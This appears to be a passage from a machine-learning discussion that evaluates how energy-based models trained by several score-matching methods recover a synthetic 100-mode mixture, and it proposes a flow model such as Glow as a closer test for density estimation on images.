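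The first three methods all trained at many noise levels and still made large errors. Comparing changes in the image and in the noise level together reduced the error by a factor of 10 or more. Yu and colleagues' method was slightly less accurate than dual score matching but took about half as long per training step.

An excess loss of 4 nats is small next to the others, but it could still include serious errors in the mode proportions, since even tenfold errors add at most 2.3 nats, as noted earlier. The scores also combine errors within and between modes, so they don't show how well any method recovered the 100 equal weights.

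All these scores are averages over points from the true mixture, so they have the same weakness as likelihood on real photographs. Yu and colleagues normalised each model by importance sampling, presumably starting from the true mixture. In practice, such an estimate would miss a deep basin far from all 100 digits. On a synthetic target, though, we can check for such a basin by running long chains and counting how many end up outside every mode. The same target would also show how closely long-run FID follows the true error.

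Natural images differ from this mixture in ways that could matter. Their modes are not round or equally wide, the number of modes is unknown, and realistic pictures of each subject vary continuously. Success on 100 digits suggests that a training method can work when modes are far apart, but it does not measure the energy that the same method learns from photographs.

A flow such as Glow could provide a closer test. It gives exact samples and exact densities for images that share much of the local structure of photographs, though they look less realistic. A researcher could train an energy-based model on those samples, compare its log-densities with the flow's, and run the long-run test on the same model. An energy-based model that failed on this target would be hard to trust on real photographs, whose true density is unknown.
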